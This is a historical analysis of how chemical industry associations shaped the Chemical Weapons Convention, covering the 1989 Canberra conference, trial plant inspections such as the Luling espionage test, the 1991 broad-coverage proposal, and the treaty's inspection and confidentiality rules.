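European motives are far less documented than American ones. For the CMA there are letters and testimony to the Senate, Olson's articles, a congressional study and Winzoski's research in the trade press. For CEFIC there is little more than the date of its statement and Bernauer's judgement that its views were similar. The German record is fuller for 1989, but it mostly covers the government's actions and VCI's response to one disgraced member. CEFIC's internal papers from autumn 1987 would help show whether its members were worried about Iraq, inspections or mainly having no say in rules that the Americans were already helping to write.

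### How a conference on exports became a conference on the treaty

On 6 March 1989 US Secretary of State James Baker announced that Australia would hold a conference of governments and chemical companies on the trade in chemicals and technology that countries could use to make weapons. The United States and Australia both belonged to the Australia Group, and the proposal fitted the concerns that Rabta had raised.

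Many developing countries disliked it. Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, had set out their objections in the May 1989 issue of the *Bulletin*. These countries feared a treaty that would sort countries into "responsible" ones, which already had chemical weapons, and "irresponsible" ones, which had to promise not to acquire them. They also feared that controls on dual-use technology would keep them from building their own industries. Kamal therefore opposed export controls and other partial measures, and wanted a complete ban that treated every country alike.

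Kamal also objected to giving countries with large chemical industries extra weight on the treaty's Executive Council. Some governments in the Middle East complained that the world was asking them to give up chemical weapons without putting equivalent pressure on a neighbour, Israel, to give up nuclear ones.

Western governments worried mainly that inspections would expose trade secrets, because their companies were private and competed through research. Among developing countries, Argentina, Brazil, China, India and Yugoslavia worried more that a rival might demand a challenge inspection to embarrass them or gather intelligence.

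Western governments replied that the controls were temporary. In July 1989 the British minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that Britain did not oppose chemical industries anywhere so long as they served peaceful purposes (Hansard, 1989). He said Britain and other producers had imposed export controls pending a comprehensive ban on chemical weapons that would include checks on industry.

Faced with a lukewarm response and a possible boycott, the organisers changed the subject of the Canberra meeting. In June the Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, told the Conference on Disarmament that the meeting would support the negotiations on the treaty. The Group of 21, the Conference's neutral and non-aligned countries, was still suspicious. On 17 August it warned that the Canberra meeting must not create an alternative to the talks in Geneva, and said it opposed any restrictions that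 could hamper the chemical industry's development or the transfer of technology for peaceful purposes.

Chemical companies and their governments responded to Rabta mainly with export controls, and the conference became a meeting about the treaty largely because developing countries resisted. *The Australia Group at 40*, a much later Australian account published by Pearls and Irritations, describes the conference as an attempt to break a deadlock over technical questions, such as how to separate chemicals relevant to weapons from those in lawful use. That was its purpose by June, but the account leaves out the original plan.

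### The joint statement at Canberra

The Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons met in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989. Bernauer counts 66 countries that attended, while the Australian prime minister, Hawke (1989), said 65. Libya and Syria stayed away. Government officials and industry representatives discussed how to protect confidential information during inspections, how the new international organisation would deal with national authorities, and how to destroy existing weapons.

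On the third day the industry representatives issued a joint statement expressing "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare" and said they would work with governments towards a global ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. They called for the destruction of all stockpiles and the factories that had made them, and said a comprehensive ban with effective checks was the only solution. The newspaper reported that 95 percent of the world's chemical producers supported the statement. Australia's chief industry delegate said the global industry had never before made a joint statement on anything.

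The major producers had been divided over inspections until then, mainly because inspections threatened trade secrets. The Los Angeles Times does not say who was on which side. Bernauer's account suggests that the main Western associations had held similar positions since 1987, so the division may have been over details, or between those associations and producers elsewhere. The division is not good evidence that the Europeans were more reluctant than the Americans.

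American, European, Japanese and Australian associations had spent months negotiating the text in private, and their last task was to win over the developing countries. The final version called for a treaty that would protect the "free and non-discriminatory exchange of chemicals and transfer of technology". This met the developing countries' main demand and also suited Western exporters, who would sell more if a treaty made export controls unnecessary.

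The statement was vague on the points that had divided the industry. The companies accepted effective verification in principle, but neither Bernauer nor the Los Angeles Times reports any commitment on which plants inspectors could enter, what records they could read or who would pay. Iraq was among the parties even though it had used chemical weapons on a very large scale the year before, so the statement cannot have demanded very much.

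The statement was still useful to the negotiators because a government could no longer easily claim that its chemical industry opposed the treaty. Kyle Olson, speaking for the CMA, said that it put civilian manufacturers behind an early conclusion of the treaty. The industry representatives had also promised to keep talking to governments, and they announced a practical way to do so.

### The industry forum in Geneva

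At Canberra, the industry representatives said they would set up an international chemical industry forum in Geneva. Its members would give the negotiators practical advice on the treaty and later help carry it out.

The forum formalised the meetings that industry representatives had been holding with negotiators since 1987. From 26 to 30 June 1989, for example, five associations met in Geneva, both among themselves and with national delegations:

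- the CMA, for the United States;
- CEFIC, for Europe;
- the Japan Chemical Industry Association;
- the Canadian Chemical Producers Association;
- the Australian Chemical Industry Council.

All five came from industrialised countries. The forum was supposed to replace these informal arrangements and bring in the industry worldwide, but Bernauer, writing in December 1989, names no association from a developing country that had agreed to join. In 1991 the forum proposed allowing inspectors to visit more plants.

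The forum gave the companies another chance to shape the treaty. Most diplomats knew little about running a chemical plant, and the companies could tell them which checks were workable before the wording was final. Bernauer expected the dialogue to make ratification easier, because it could remove objections before the treaty reached national parliaments.

CEFIC represented Europe at the June meeting, and Bernauer does not list the British or German associations separately. They could settle any disagreement about inspections within CEFIC before anyone spoke to the negotiators, which may be one reason so little evidence of their separate views remains.

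## Trial inspections of working chemical plants, 1986–1991

Industry experts could tell the negotiators which checks they thought would work in a chemical plant, but nobody could be sure until inspectors had tried them. From 1986, governments ran national trial inspections, in which a team visited a chemical plant or military base in its own country under rules that diplomats were still drafting. During one trial at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, the organisers also asked an engineer to see what secrets he could collect.

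### Why governments rehearsed

No existing inspection system offered much guidance. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, kept accounts of only three elements (plutonium, uranium and thorium), and their radioactivity made them easy to detect. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors at missile factories monitored the gates rather than the production lines. Chemical inspectors would go inside and check for a great many substances. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991), a paper for an Italian research institute, reported a widespread view that the chemical treaty could put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control agreement.

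Planners also had little idea how many inspectors the new organisation would need. The Government of Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) found the necessary resources very difficult to estimate without trial inspections of existing facilities. The study left out challenge inspections, partly because it assumed that they required immediate and full access, which would leave only one way to conduct them, though Britain later tested another.

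Greco saw the trials as a way to prepare governments for their duties under the treaty and to gather practical information that could improve its text. Companies also had a reason to take part, since a manufacturer that hosted a trial could find out which of its secrets inspections could expose while there was still time to ask for better rules.

### The countries that took part

In June 1986, Australia reported a trial inspection in its chemical industry to the Conference on Disarmament, according to the catalogue of the Harvard Sussex Program (HSP) on chemical and biological weapons. A more organised round followed in 1988 and 1989, including the West German trial of February 1989. The Conference's *National trial inspections* (1989), the final report by the diplomat who chaired the discussions, summarises this round.

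Governments then ran many more trials. The Conference on Disarmament's list of documents for 1990 includes 17 papers on trials in 12 countries: Austria, Britain, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, France, India, the Netherlands, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and the two German states. Australia and the United States also held trials, which brings the total to at least 14 countries.

Ten of the 17 papers concerned challenge inspections, which had become one of the hardest issues in the talks. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia both tried one at a military site, and Czechoslovakia and East Germany also tried one at a chemical plant. India and Yugoslavia, which had worried that rivals would abuse challenge inspections, each reported only a "national trial inspection".

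The trials continued as the treaty changed. According to a later Conference on Disarmament list, Australia reported a trial inspection of a "Schedule 3/other relevant facility" in February 1992. "Other relevant" facilities were the many plants making unscheduled organic chemicals, which negotiators had only recently begun to bring under routine inspection.

### From notice to report

By February 1989 the draft treaty came with a model facility agreement for Schedule 2 plants (Conference on Disarmament, *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons*, 1989). Under this model, the two sides would agree in advance how confidential each kind of information was. A government and a company could begin a trial of a routine inspection by filling in the model agreement for a real plant to see whether it made sense there.

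The company then received notice of the visit, and its staff escorted the inspectors while they checked the plant against the company's declaration. A challenge inspection left much less time to prepare, so the two sides had to settle most questions of access on the spot. Under the draft rules, the host could propose changes to the inspection plan, but the inspectors made the final decision.

Afterwards the team wrote up the visit, and its government submitted a paper to the conference in Geneva. These papers were often short. The second American report (United States, 1990) had 15 pages, and France's *Second trial request inspection* (1991) had six. Other delegations could learn what a government had concluded, but a six-page paper had little room for the evidence.

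### The locked container

The second American trial, which the government reported in June 1990, dealt with a problem with repeat inspections. Inspectors need the drawings and documents from the previous visit, or they have to start again. But if they take copies back to headquarters, a single leak there could expose the secrets of many companies.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the host company installed a locked container at the plant to hold the sensitive documents and drawings that the inspectors would need on later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings, descriptions of operating procedures, or piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how the pipes, valves and gauges of a process fit together.

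Nuclear safeguards agreements already provided for inspectors to examine some information on the inspected country's premises. The chemical weapons negotiators were discussing how to classify confidential information by February 1989, and by late 1991 their draft had a category for information that must never leave the inspected plant. The trial showed that a team could work under this restriction and still write a report.

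A locked container protects only the documents inside it. Inspectors still read them, and an engineer's own sketch or calculation could contain the most valuable detail. The company also keeps the documents between visits, so inspectors need a seal or some other assurance that nobody has altered them.

In 1991 Sweden went further and proposed giving up facility agreements altogether, so the Technical Secretariat would not have had to store detailed information about individual plants. But the chemical industry strongly supported the agreements because they took account of what was sensitive at each site.

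### The espionage test at Luling

The third American trial took place at a plant belonging to Monsanto's agricultural company. Will Carpenter, the chair of the CMA's work group, came from the same business.

The government's report is dated 14 August 1991. The next day the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, introduced a paper on a trial challenge inspection at a commercial chemical plant in 1990, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Six Hundred and Second Plenary Meeting* (1991). He did not name the plant, but it was almost certainly Luling. He called the trial a "productive experience" and left the details to the paper.

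One member of the team was a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know how the Luling plant operated. His assignment was to see how much useful proprietary information he could collect during the inspection. He looked around the plant, went through its records, and worked out enough about the production process to save a potential competitor significant development time and money.

Scientists also carried out environmental sampling for the trial. Their report, *Environmental sampling and analysis in support of NTI-3*, covers topics including air, soil, water, herbicides and organic phosphorus compounds. Nerve agents such as sarin are also organic phosphorus compounds, so it is difficult to look for traces of a weapon at a plant that handles harmless compounds of the same family.

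The Office of Technology Assessment thought that the espionage result might be a worst case, for three reasons:

- the engineer could concentrate on spying for two and a half days;
- he did not perform any regular inspection duties;
- his hosts supervised him less closely than the rest of the team.

These are good reasons. The final treaty limits a routine inspection to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 plant. A spy at most commercial plants would therefore have much less time than the Monsanto engineer had. He would also have to do an inspector's job, because his colleagues would probably notice if he didn't. Luling was also apparently a trial of a challenge inspection, which a chemical company is less likely to face than a routine one.

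In other ways the test may have understated the danger. A security consultant told the office that an inspector who intended to spy would arrive with extensive knowledge of the plant and a list of specific questions. The Monsanto engineer had no such knowledge of Luling, although he may have known how his company generally designed its processes. He also made only one visit, while the treaty allows up to two routine inspections a year at a commercial site.

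The trial cannot show how much each of these conditions mattered, because all of them applied to its only engineer. The organisers could have sent a second engineer with normal duties and a normal escort. If the second engineer had learned nearly as much, supervision would have been poor protection, and companies would have had to restrict what any inspector could see. If the second had learned little, well-trained escorts might have been enough.

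It would also have helped to know how much the engineer learned from the plant itself and how much from its records, because a company can withhold records far more easily than it can hide a reactor.

The finding that a competitor could have saved "significant" time and money is vague because it gives no figure for either. Monsanto also had some reason to want an alarming result, because it strengthened the industry's case for better protection of trade secrets. But the US government, which wanted the treaty, still presented the result to the other negotiators, so the finding is hard to dismiss as industry lobbying.

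The industry continued to support inspections despite this result. In June 1991, the year after the trial, the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed opening more plants to inspectors, provided the rules protected legitimate business secrets. Carpenter was involved in both the treaty work and the Monsanto business that hosted the trial, so the association's leaders very probably knew what the engineer had found. They seem to have treated it as a problem that better rules could solve.

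### Precautions for later inspections

In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment recommended precautions that would have made the engineer's task harder. A company could train senior managers to escort inspectors and plan a route that avoided areas unrelated to the treaty. It could also put away documents, switch off computers and cover sensitive equipment.

Some of these measures were very cheap. A piece of tape over a gauge or label might work as well as an expensive cover, and staff could sometimes turn an object around or move it to another room. But covering a control panel might interfere with production. The office warned that companies that did not plan carefully would tend to protect too much and waste money.

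Records were a harder problem because many plants make both listed and unlisted chemicals and keep their raw-material records together. The office suggested separate accounts for the listed chemicals, so that inspectors could audit those without seeing the rest. But some inspectors might insist on checking all the accounts, because a company could leave something out of the separate set to make it look correct. A company might refuse that request because it was hiding diverted chemicals or because it wanted to keep its profit margins secret.

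The office also wanted the government to run more trials at commercial plants, this time mainly to train officials and company staff. The Pentagon already had a programme that helped defence contractors prepare for arms control inspections, and the office thought other chemical manufacturers could use a civilian version.

### Random access at British military sites

In four trials at military sites, Britain tested a different way of protecting secrets, called "random selective access". Inspectors choose some of a site's buildings or rooms at random instead of entering them all. The method was meant for challenge inspections of places important to national security, but it might also suit a large chemical works, which has many buildings and may have only a few secrets.

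Suppose, for example, that a site has 50 rooms and inspectors choose 10 at random. They have a 20 percent chance of entering the one room that contains a valuable secret. If illegal production has left evidence in five rooms, they have about a 69 percent chance of entering at least one of them. The method is therefore much more likely to find a violation that leaves evidence in many places than to expose a secret kept in one, though inspectors would also miss a violation confined to a single room 80 percent of the time.

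According to Greco, Britain concluded from the four trials that inspectors could effectively check even very sensitive sites, such as nuclear weapons stores. Some American officials at the time wanted a limited right to refuse challenge inspections. The British conclusion was a useful argument against this, because a government that could protect its nuclear secrets during an inspection had less reason to keep inspectors out.

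In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia proposed a system of graduated, managed access for challenge inspections. In August Ledogar told the Conference on Disarmament that the idea had general support, although some delegations wanted stronger rights of access for inspectors and others wanted more protection for sensitive sites. All four sponsors, except possibly Japan, had run trial inspections. The British trials probably influenced the proposal most because they had tested limited access directly, but the Americans could also draw on their own recent trial challenge inspection.

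### What a willing host can prove

The companies that opened their plants for trials had agreed to the visits and presumably had nothing illegal to hide. A trial at such a plant can show how many people an inspection needs, how long it takes and how much it disrupts production, but not whether inspectors would catch a company that was cheating. To test that, the organisers would have had to hide something, for instance by running a harmless substitute for a banned chemical through the equipment and cleaning up before the inspectors arrived. East Germany discussed a related problem in a 1990 paper on "memory effects", the traces that earlier production leaves in a plant.

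According to Greco, several governments reported that inspectors and their hosts had to cooperate to solve confidentiality problems quickly. That is probably true, but cooperation was unusually easy in national trials because the inspectors and the company came from the same country and both usually wanted the exercise to succeed. Foreign inspectors would have less reason to trust a company's claim that a document was a trade secret, and a company with something to hide could use such claims to delay them.

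The companies that volunteered may also have differed from the rest of the industry. Small custom producers had more to lose than Monsanto did from a single leak of confidential information, so they had less reason to volunteer. They could learn very little about their own risk from successful trials at large companies.

A trial inspection that exposes valuable information is stronger evidence about the risk to trade secrets than one that exposes none. The Monsanto engineer's success proves that an inspector could learn valuable information at Luling, even if the conditions were artificial. The second American trial, in which no confidential drawings left the site, proves only that one cooperative team followed the rules. The Luling result was also more useful to the industry because it came about two years before governments finished the treaty, while companies could still press for [limits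 on what inspectors could see and take away].

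## The 1991 industry proposal to inspect more plants

In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts asked the negotiators to let inspectors into many more commercial plants. At the time, the draft treaty concentrated routine inspections on plants that made listed dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The associations wanted the treaty to cover every chemical plant in the world that could make a warfare agent or one of its ingredients. Inspectors would choose among these plants at random.

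The CMA had changed its position. Eighteen months earlier, Bernauer had reported that it opposed any extension of the planned checks on commercial plants. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the associations would accept such broad coverage only if the inspection procedures let companies protect their legitimate business interests.

Will Carpenter made the industry's case in *Completing the Chemical Weapons Convention: An Industry View*, an article in the March 1992 issue of the Federation of American Scientists' *Bulletin*. On 1 May he, Ambassador Ledogar and Matthew Meselson testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In a letter after the hearing, the CMA thanked the committee's chairman, Claiborne Pell, for supporting the industry's position on verification. It added that it had brought foreign trade associations into a common position and that its member companies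 had hosted five trial inspections, most of them at commercial plants.

### The equal-burden argument

Every inspection takes staff time and may disrupt production or expose a trade secret. If inspectors went mainly to Western plants, Western companies would bear most of this burden while their competitors elsewhere bore little. The Office of Technology Assessment, citing Carpenter's article, reports that wider coverage was meant to spread the burden more fairly among member states while keeping any one plant unlikely to be inspected.

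The table gives an illustration. All of its numbers are invented, and it assumes that inspectors visit no plant more than once a year.

| | Only plants with listed chemicals | All capable plants |
|---|---|---|
| Plants open to inspection | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Of these, in Western countries | 800 | 5,000 |
| Inspections a year | 200 | 200 |
| Chance that a given plant has a visit in a year | 20% | 2% |
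| Average time between visits | 5 years | 50 years |
| Inspections at Western plants | 160 | 100 |
| Western share of inspections | 80% | 50% |

Western companies benefit in this example because their plants receive 60 fewer visits a year in total, and the chance of a visit to any plant that was already covered falls by 90%. A spy on the OPCW's staff would also find it much harder to reach a particular plant, because nobody could influence the random selection.

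The gain depends on the number of inspections staying at 200. If governments paid for ten times as many, each plant would still have a 20 percent chance of a visit, and inspections at Western plants would rise from 160 to 1,000. Companies could reasonably expect governments not to spend that much.

The broad system would also have affected Western companies unequally. A company with ten plants on the original list and 40 ordinary plants could expect two visits a year under the narrow system and one under the broad system. But a company that owned only ordinary plants would go from no risk of a routine inspection to some risk. The associations were asking such companies to take on part of a burden that would otherwise have fallen on others in the industry.

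There was also a security argument for the proposal. A government that wanted to make weapons secretly could use an ordinary plant, which routine inspectors would never visit under the narrow system. A 2 percent chance of inspection each year would give inspectors about an 18 percent chance of visiting that plant at least once in ten years. But with a fixed number of inspections, covering more plants would mean fewer visits to those that already had the most dangerous ingredients. For a plant that handled listed chemicals, the chance of at least one visit in ten years would fall from 89 percent to 18 percent.

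The proposal probably appealed to the associations partly because it made them look generous while placing little burden on companies, since it covered every plant but each would rarely be inspected. But the gap in the narrow system was real, and the companies could have kept quiet about it.

### How governments narrowed the proposal

The US government favoured the proposal at first. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it then became concerned about some highly sensitive military facilities that produced or stored chemicals covered by the treaty. Under the broad system, foreign inspectors could have made routine visits to these sites even if no one suspected a violation. American negotiators therefore narrowed the definition of the plants open to routine inspection.

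Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition because they feared that inspections would hold back their young chemical industries. The equal-burden argument was unlikely to persuade them, since their own companies would have taken on some of the burden that Western companies hoped to shed.

By June 1992 governments had still not agreed on how much of the industry to cover. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the chairman of the negotiating committee described this as the most difficult question about verification in the chemical industry. He summed up the extreme positions as "deep and narrow", "broad and shallow" and "nothing beyond Schedule 3 facilities". The industry's proposal was close to "broad and shallow".

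His compromise was to make many plants file declarations but to inspect fewer of them, and less thoroughly. A site making unlisted organic chemicals would have to declare itself only if it produced more than 200 tonnes a year. The threshold was lower, at 30 tonnes, for compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because these elements occur in many chemical warfare agents. Sarin, for example, contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. Inspections of these ordinary plants would begin in the fourth year after the treaty took effect, unless member states decided otherwise in the third year in light of experience.

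The compromise also changed the criterion for inspection from what a plant could make, as the industry had proposed, to what it had made in the previous year. This exempted plants with suitable equipment but a small output, as well as depots that only stored chemicals. The exemption for depots would have met part of the American concern about military sites. The treaty also exempts sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons, which probably benefits some munitions plants.

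The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the negotiators had expanded the inspection system considerably in response to the proposal, but less than the industry had suggested. Carpenter was pleased with the industry's overall influence on the treaty. He said in late 1992 that good communication had enabled the industry "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would make the treaty technically sound.

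### Military secrets in the negotiations

American negotiators often stressed companies' worries about trade secrets. But the Office of Technology Assessment thought that protecting national security information from foreign spies had been a much greater problem in the talks, particularly over challenge inspections of military and intelligence facilities.

The chairman's account of the dispute over challenge inspections supports this. Some governments wanted to give the inspected country only a few hours to prepare, others wanted 72 or 144 hours, and somebody had suggested six months. Some wanted inspectors to have almost unrestricted access, while others wanted the right, in exceptional cases, to offer only a flight over the site. In 1991 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had listed the conduct of challenge inspections among the matters governments still had to settle.

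The chairman's draft allowed the inspected country between 48 and 120 hours to prepare for a challenge inspection. By autumn 2025 no member state had requested one, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference.

By comparison, the rules for Schedule 2 plants caused little trouble, and in June 1992 the chairman described their thresholds as agreed. The coverage of ordinary plants was still in dispute. The American industry had offered to open more plants than its government would accept. The government had turned against broad coverage, again because of military secrecy rather than pressure from chemical companies.

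### The final thresholds and limits

In the treaty, a "plant site" is a whole factory complex, and a "plant" is one production unit within it. Companies declare sites, and inspectors concentrate on the relevant plants. The chairman noted that this apparently technical distinction had led to some of the most stubborn disputes in the talks.

The limits for listed chemicals come from two parts of the treaty's Verification Annex: the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. Quantities in the table are per year.

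| Class of plant | Declaration above | Routine inspection above | Minimum notice | Maximum length | Visits per site a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g | Any declared facility | 24 hours | Set in the facility agreement | Depends on the facility |
| Schedule 2: BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 |
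| Schedule 2: ingredients of weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2, within a national limit |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2, within a national limit |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2, within a national limit |

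Inspectors and the host country can agree to extend a visit. Unlike for Schedule 2 chemicals, only production counts towards the thresholds for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals.

The associations obtained random selection for Schedule 3 plants and ordinary plants. A computer program picks these, giving weight to equitable geographical distribution and to what the Technical Secretariat knows about each site. Inspectors choose Schedule 2 plants mainly by the risk they pose, and the chairman had insisted that Schedule 2 inspections would not be reduced to the lighter procedures used elsewhere. A Western company with a Schedule 2 plant therefore did not get the dilution shown in the illustrative table, because its plant was never pooled with all the others.

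The national limit covers Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals together. Each year, a country can receive at most three inspections plus 5 percent of the number of sites it has declared in these classes, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections, or one for every 12 or 13 sites. The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites, so a country with 1,000 sites can receive only one inspection for every 50. The formula favours companies in countries with large chemical industries, which in 1992 were mostly Western.

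### A plant making 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol

Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that is one chemical step away from mustard gas, is listed in Schedule 2. A plant that makes 40 tonnes of it a year is well above the thresholds for declaration (1 tonne) and inspection (10 tonnes).

By early November each year, the plant's government must declare how much thiodiglycol the company expects to make the next year, and when. By the end of March, it must report how much the company made the previous year. If the company decides to make an additional batch, the government must declare it at least five days before production begins. The declarations also cover what the chemical is for, such as sale to an ink maker.

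A plant that opens after the treaty's early years has its first inspection within a year of its first declaration. Inspectors look at how much thiodiglycol and raw material the plant usually stores, how much it could produce, and how easily somebody could convert the plant to make a toxic agent. Their assessment affects how often they return. They also draft a facility agreement, which the government and the OPCW normally conclude within 90 days.

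After that, inspectors may visit up to twice a year, with 48 hours' notice, and stay for up to four days. If the company cut output to eight tonnes, the plant would still be open to inspection for three more years, because the treaty counts output from the previous three calendar years.

The plant's customers may have duties too. An ink maker that uses 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year can be inspected, while one that uses five tonnes only has to provide data for a declaration.

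A plant that makes 40 tonnes of phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, or of an unlisted sulphur compound must declare it, but that output does not make the plant subject to routine inspection. A plant that makes 40 tonnes of an unlisted organic chemical without phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine does not even have to declare it. Under the industry's 1991 proposal, inspectors could have chosen any of these plants at random if its equipment could make weapons or their ingredients.

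### Inspections since 1997

By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 member states, an average of about 170 a year since the treaty took effect. The pace was slow at first, with only about 120 inspections of commercial plants by mid-June 1999.

The American industry had argued for equal burdens, but American plants seem to have had none of these early inspections. Steve Goldman, whose office at the US Department of Commerce handles companies' declarations, said in 2002 that his office had hosted 35 inspections since May 2000, or roughly 15 a year. It was processing more than 700 declarations annually, or about 50 for every inspection.

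The number of declarations was also far below the Office of Technology Assessment's early estimate of at least 10,000 American plants for unlisted chemicals alone. Part of the difference is that companies declare whole sites, which may contain several plants, but that can hardly explain all of it. Most American declarations concern unlisted chemicals, for which a company has to give only production ranges and site information, according to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that collects the declarations.

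India's record gives some idea of how the wider coverage affected a developing country. Its National Authority counted 393 inspections by 30 November 2024, about 8 percent of the OPCW's total. They fell into these classes:

- 15 at Schedule 1 facilities;
- 100 at Schedule 2 plants;
- 52 at Schedule 3 plants;
- 226 at plants making unlisted organic chemicals.

More than half of India's inspections were at the kind of plant that the associations had wanted to add in 1991. India received 22 inspections in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 24 in the first 11 months of 2024. In those three years, 17, 16 and 19 inspections counted towards the national limit, which cannot exceed 20. India, which had been among the countries most worried about abuse of challenge inspections, now receives almost as many of these routine inspections as the treaty allows any country.

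The wider coverage has very probably spread the burden of inspections more evenly across countries. If inspections had covered only listed chemicals, inspectors would have had much less reason to visit India, though they might have visited its Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants more often. The OPCW's count of more than 80 inspected countries is weaker evidence, because a country with one inspection counts as much as a country with 393.

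The burden is less even between individual plants because of the national limit. If the United States had 600 sites subject to the limit (an illustrative figure), each could expect an inspection at most about once every 30 years. In a country with 20 such sites and up to four inspections a year, each might be inspected every five years. The associations had asked for a fairer distribution among countries, and companies in countries with large chemical industries got a more favorable result than that.

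## The confidentiality rules the industry won

A plant that inspectors visit once in 30 years could still lose a trade secret on that visit, as a Monsanto engineer had shown at Luling. The treaty's Verification Annex limits what inspectors can learn at a plant, and a separate *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* also covers what they do with the information afterwards. Paragraph 13 of the confidentiality annex allows a member state to take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidentiality, provided it still demonstrates that it is obeying the treaty.

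These rights belong to states, so a company can use them only through its government. The OPCW's staff also follow a much more detailed Policy on Confidentiality, which member states adopted in 1997 and the OPCW (2017) later reissued in revised form.

### Before the visit

Part II of the Verification Annex gives each member state a say in who inspects its plants. The Technical Secretariat must send every government the names, nationalities, ranks and professional backgrounds of the inspectors it proposes. A government can refuse anyone on the list within 30 days without giving a reason. It can also object to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once a government has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the inspection team.

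A Schedule 2 plant may get only 48 hours' notice of an inspection, so a company worried about an inspector who used to work for a competitor has to check the list of inspectors well in advance and persuade its government to object. A government with something to hide could abuse the right to object by refusing the most capable inspectors. If refusals leave too few people to inspect a country, the Director-General, who heads the Technical Secretariat, can take the matter to the Executive Council.

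The Confidentiality Annex extends some of this control to office staff in The Hague. The Technical Secretariat must notify a government at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities in that country.

Companies can protect particular equipment through a facility agreement. Under paragraph 16 of the Confidentiality Annex, the agreement must specify which areas inspectors may enter, how the plant will store confidential documents, how the two sides will handle samples, and which records and instruments inspectors may use. A company with an unusual reactor layout can therefore have the limits in writing before inspectors arrive. The agreement also gives a fairly good indication of where a plant's secrets are, and the OPCW lists it among the documents that may need protection.

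Plants that make Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals have no facility agreement unless their government asks for one. Their managers have to rely on the general rules and the shorter visits.

### During the visit

Part X of the Verification Annex contains the rules for managed access. Paragraph 48 lists measures that a host state may take to protect information unrelated to chemical weapons:

- removing sensitive papers from offices;
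- covering, or "shrouding", sensitive displays, stores and equipment;
- logging off computers and turning off instruments that display data;
- restricting sample analysis to whether listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present;
- asking inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random, as Britain had done in its trials at military sites;
- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to certain areas.

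The host might still answer the inspectors' question, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

This list comes from the rules for challenge inspections, but paragraph 13 of the Confidentiality Annex allows similar measures during routine inspections. Under the US rules in BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, a company tells the government's "Host Team", which accompanies the inspectors, what it considers confidential. The company may cover or remove anything the Host Team judges irrelevant or unnecessary to the inspection.

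American officials have a good deal of influence over what the inspectors see, but less over what they report. A government can mark a fact as confidential. Under the OPCW's policy, however, the inspectors can still include that fact in their preliminary findings if, after consulting the government, they still consider it relevant to compliance.

Access to plant records depends on the class of plant. At Schedule 2 plants, inspectors may examine the records they consider relevant, within the terms of the facility agreement. At plants that make Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals, they may see records only if the host state agrees that this would help the inspection. At any plant, inspectors may ask only for information they need, and they may not record unrelated information they come across.

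Representatives of the plant or its government normally take the samples while the inspectors watch, and the government may keep duplicates. Where possible, the analysis takes place at the plant. A team can limit what it learns by having its instrument compare each substance with a library of listed chemicals and display only the matches. This lets the inspectors confirm that a pipe contains no sarin without learning what else is in it.

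The treaty lets inspectors send samples to outside laboratories approved by the OPCW if they think it necessary, but for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals they need the host state's agreement. The US Senate approved the treaty on the condition that no samples leave the country.

A chemist could also work out what a plant makes from residue on a boot or a filter, so a host may ask inspectors to change their clothes, leave personal belongings outside a building or clean their equipment an extra time. If that isn't enough, inspectors have to leave part or all of an instrument at the plant.

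### Storage in The Hague

The Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to take as little confidential information from a plant as it can. What it does take falls into three classes, depending on the harm a leak could do to the treaty, a state, a company or a person.

| Class | Harm from a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm | Routine confidential correspondence, general reports on inspections |
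| Protected | Possibly substantial damage | Unpublished information about production processes, inspection reports, facility agreements |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | Process conditions, flow diagrams, samples, detailed customer lists |

A government chooses the confidentiality class for any information it provides, including its companies' declarations. If it reveals something sensitive during an inspection without naming a class, the inspectors must treat that information as highly protected. A classification lasts indefinitely unless the government sets a time limit or later agrees to change it.

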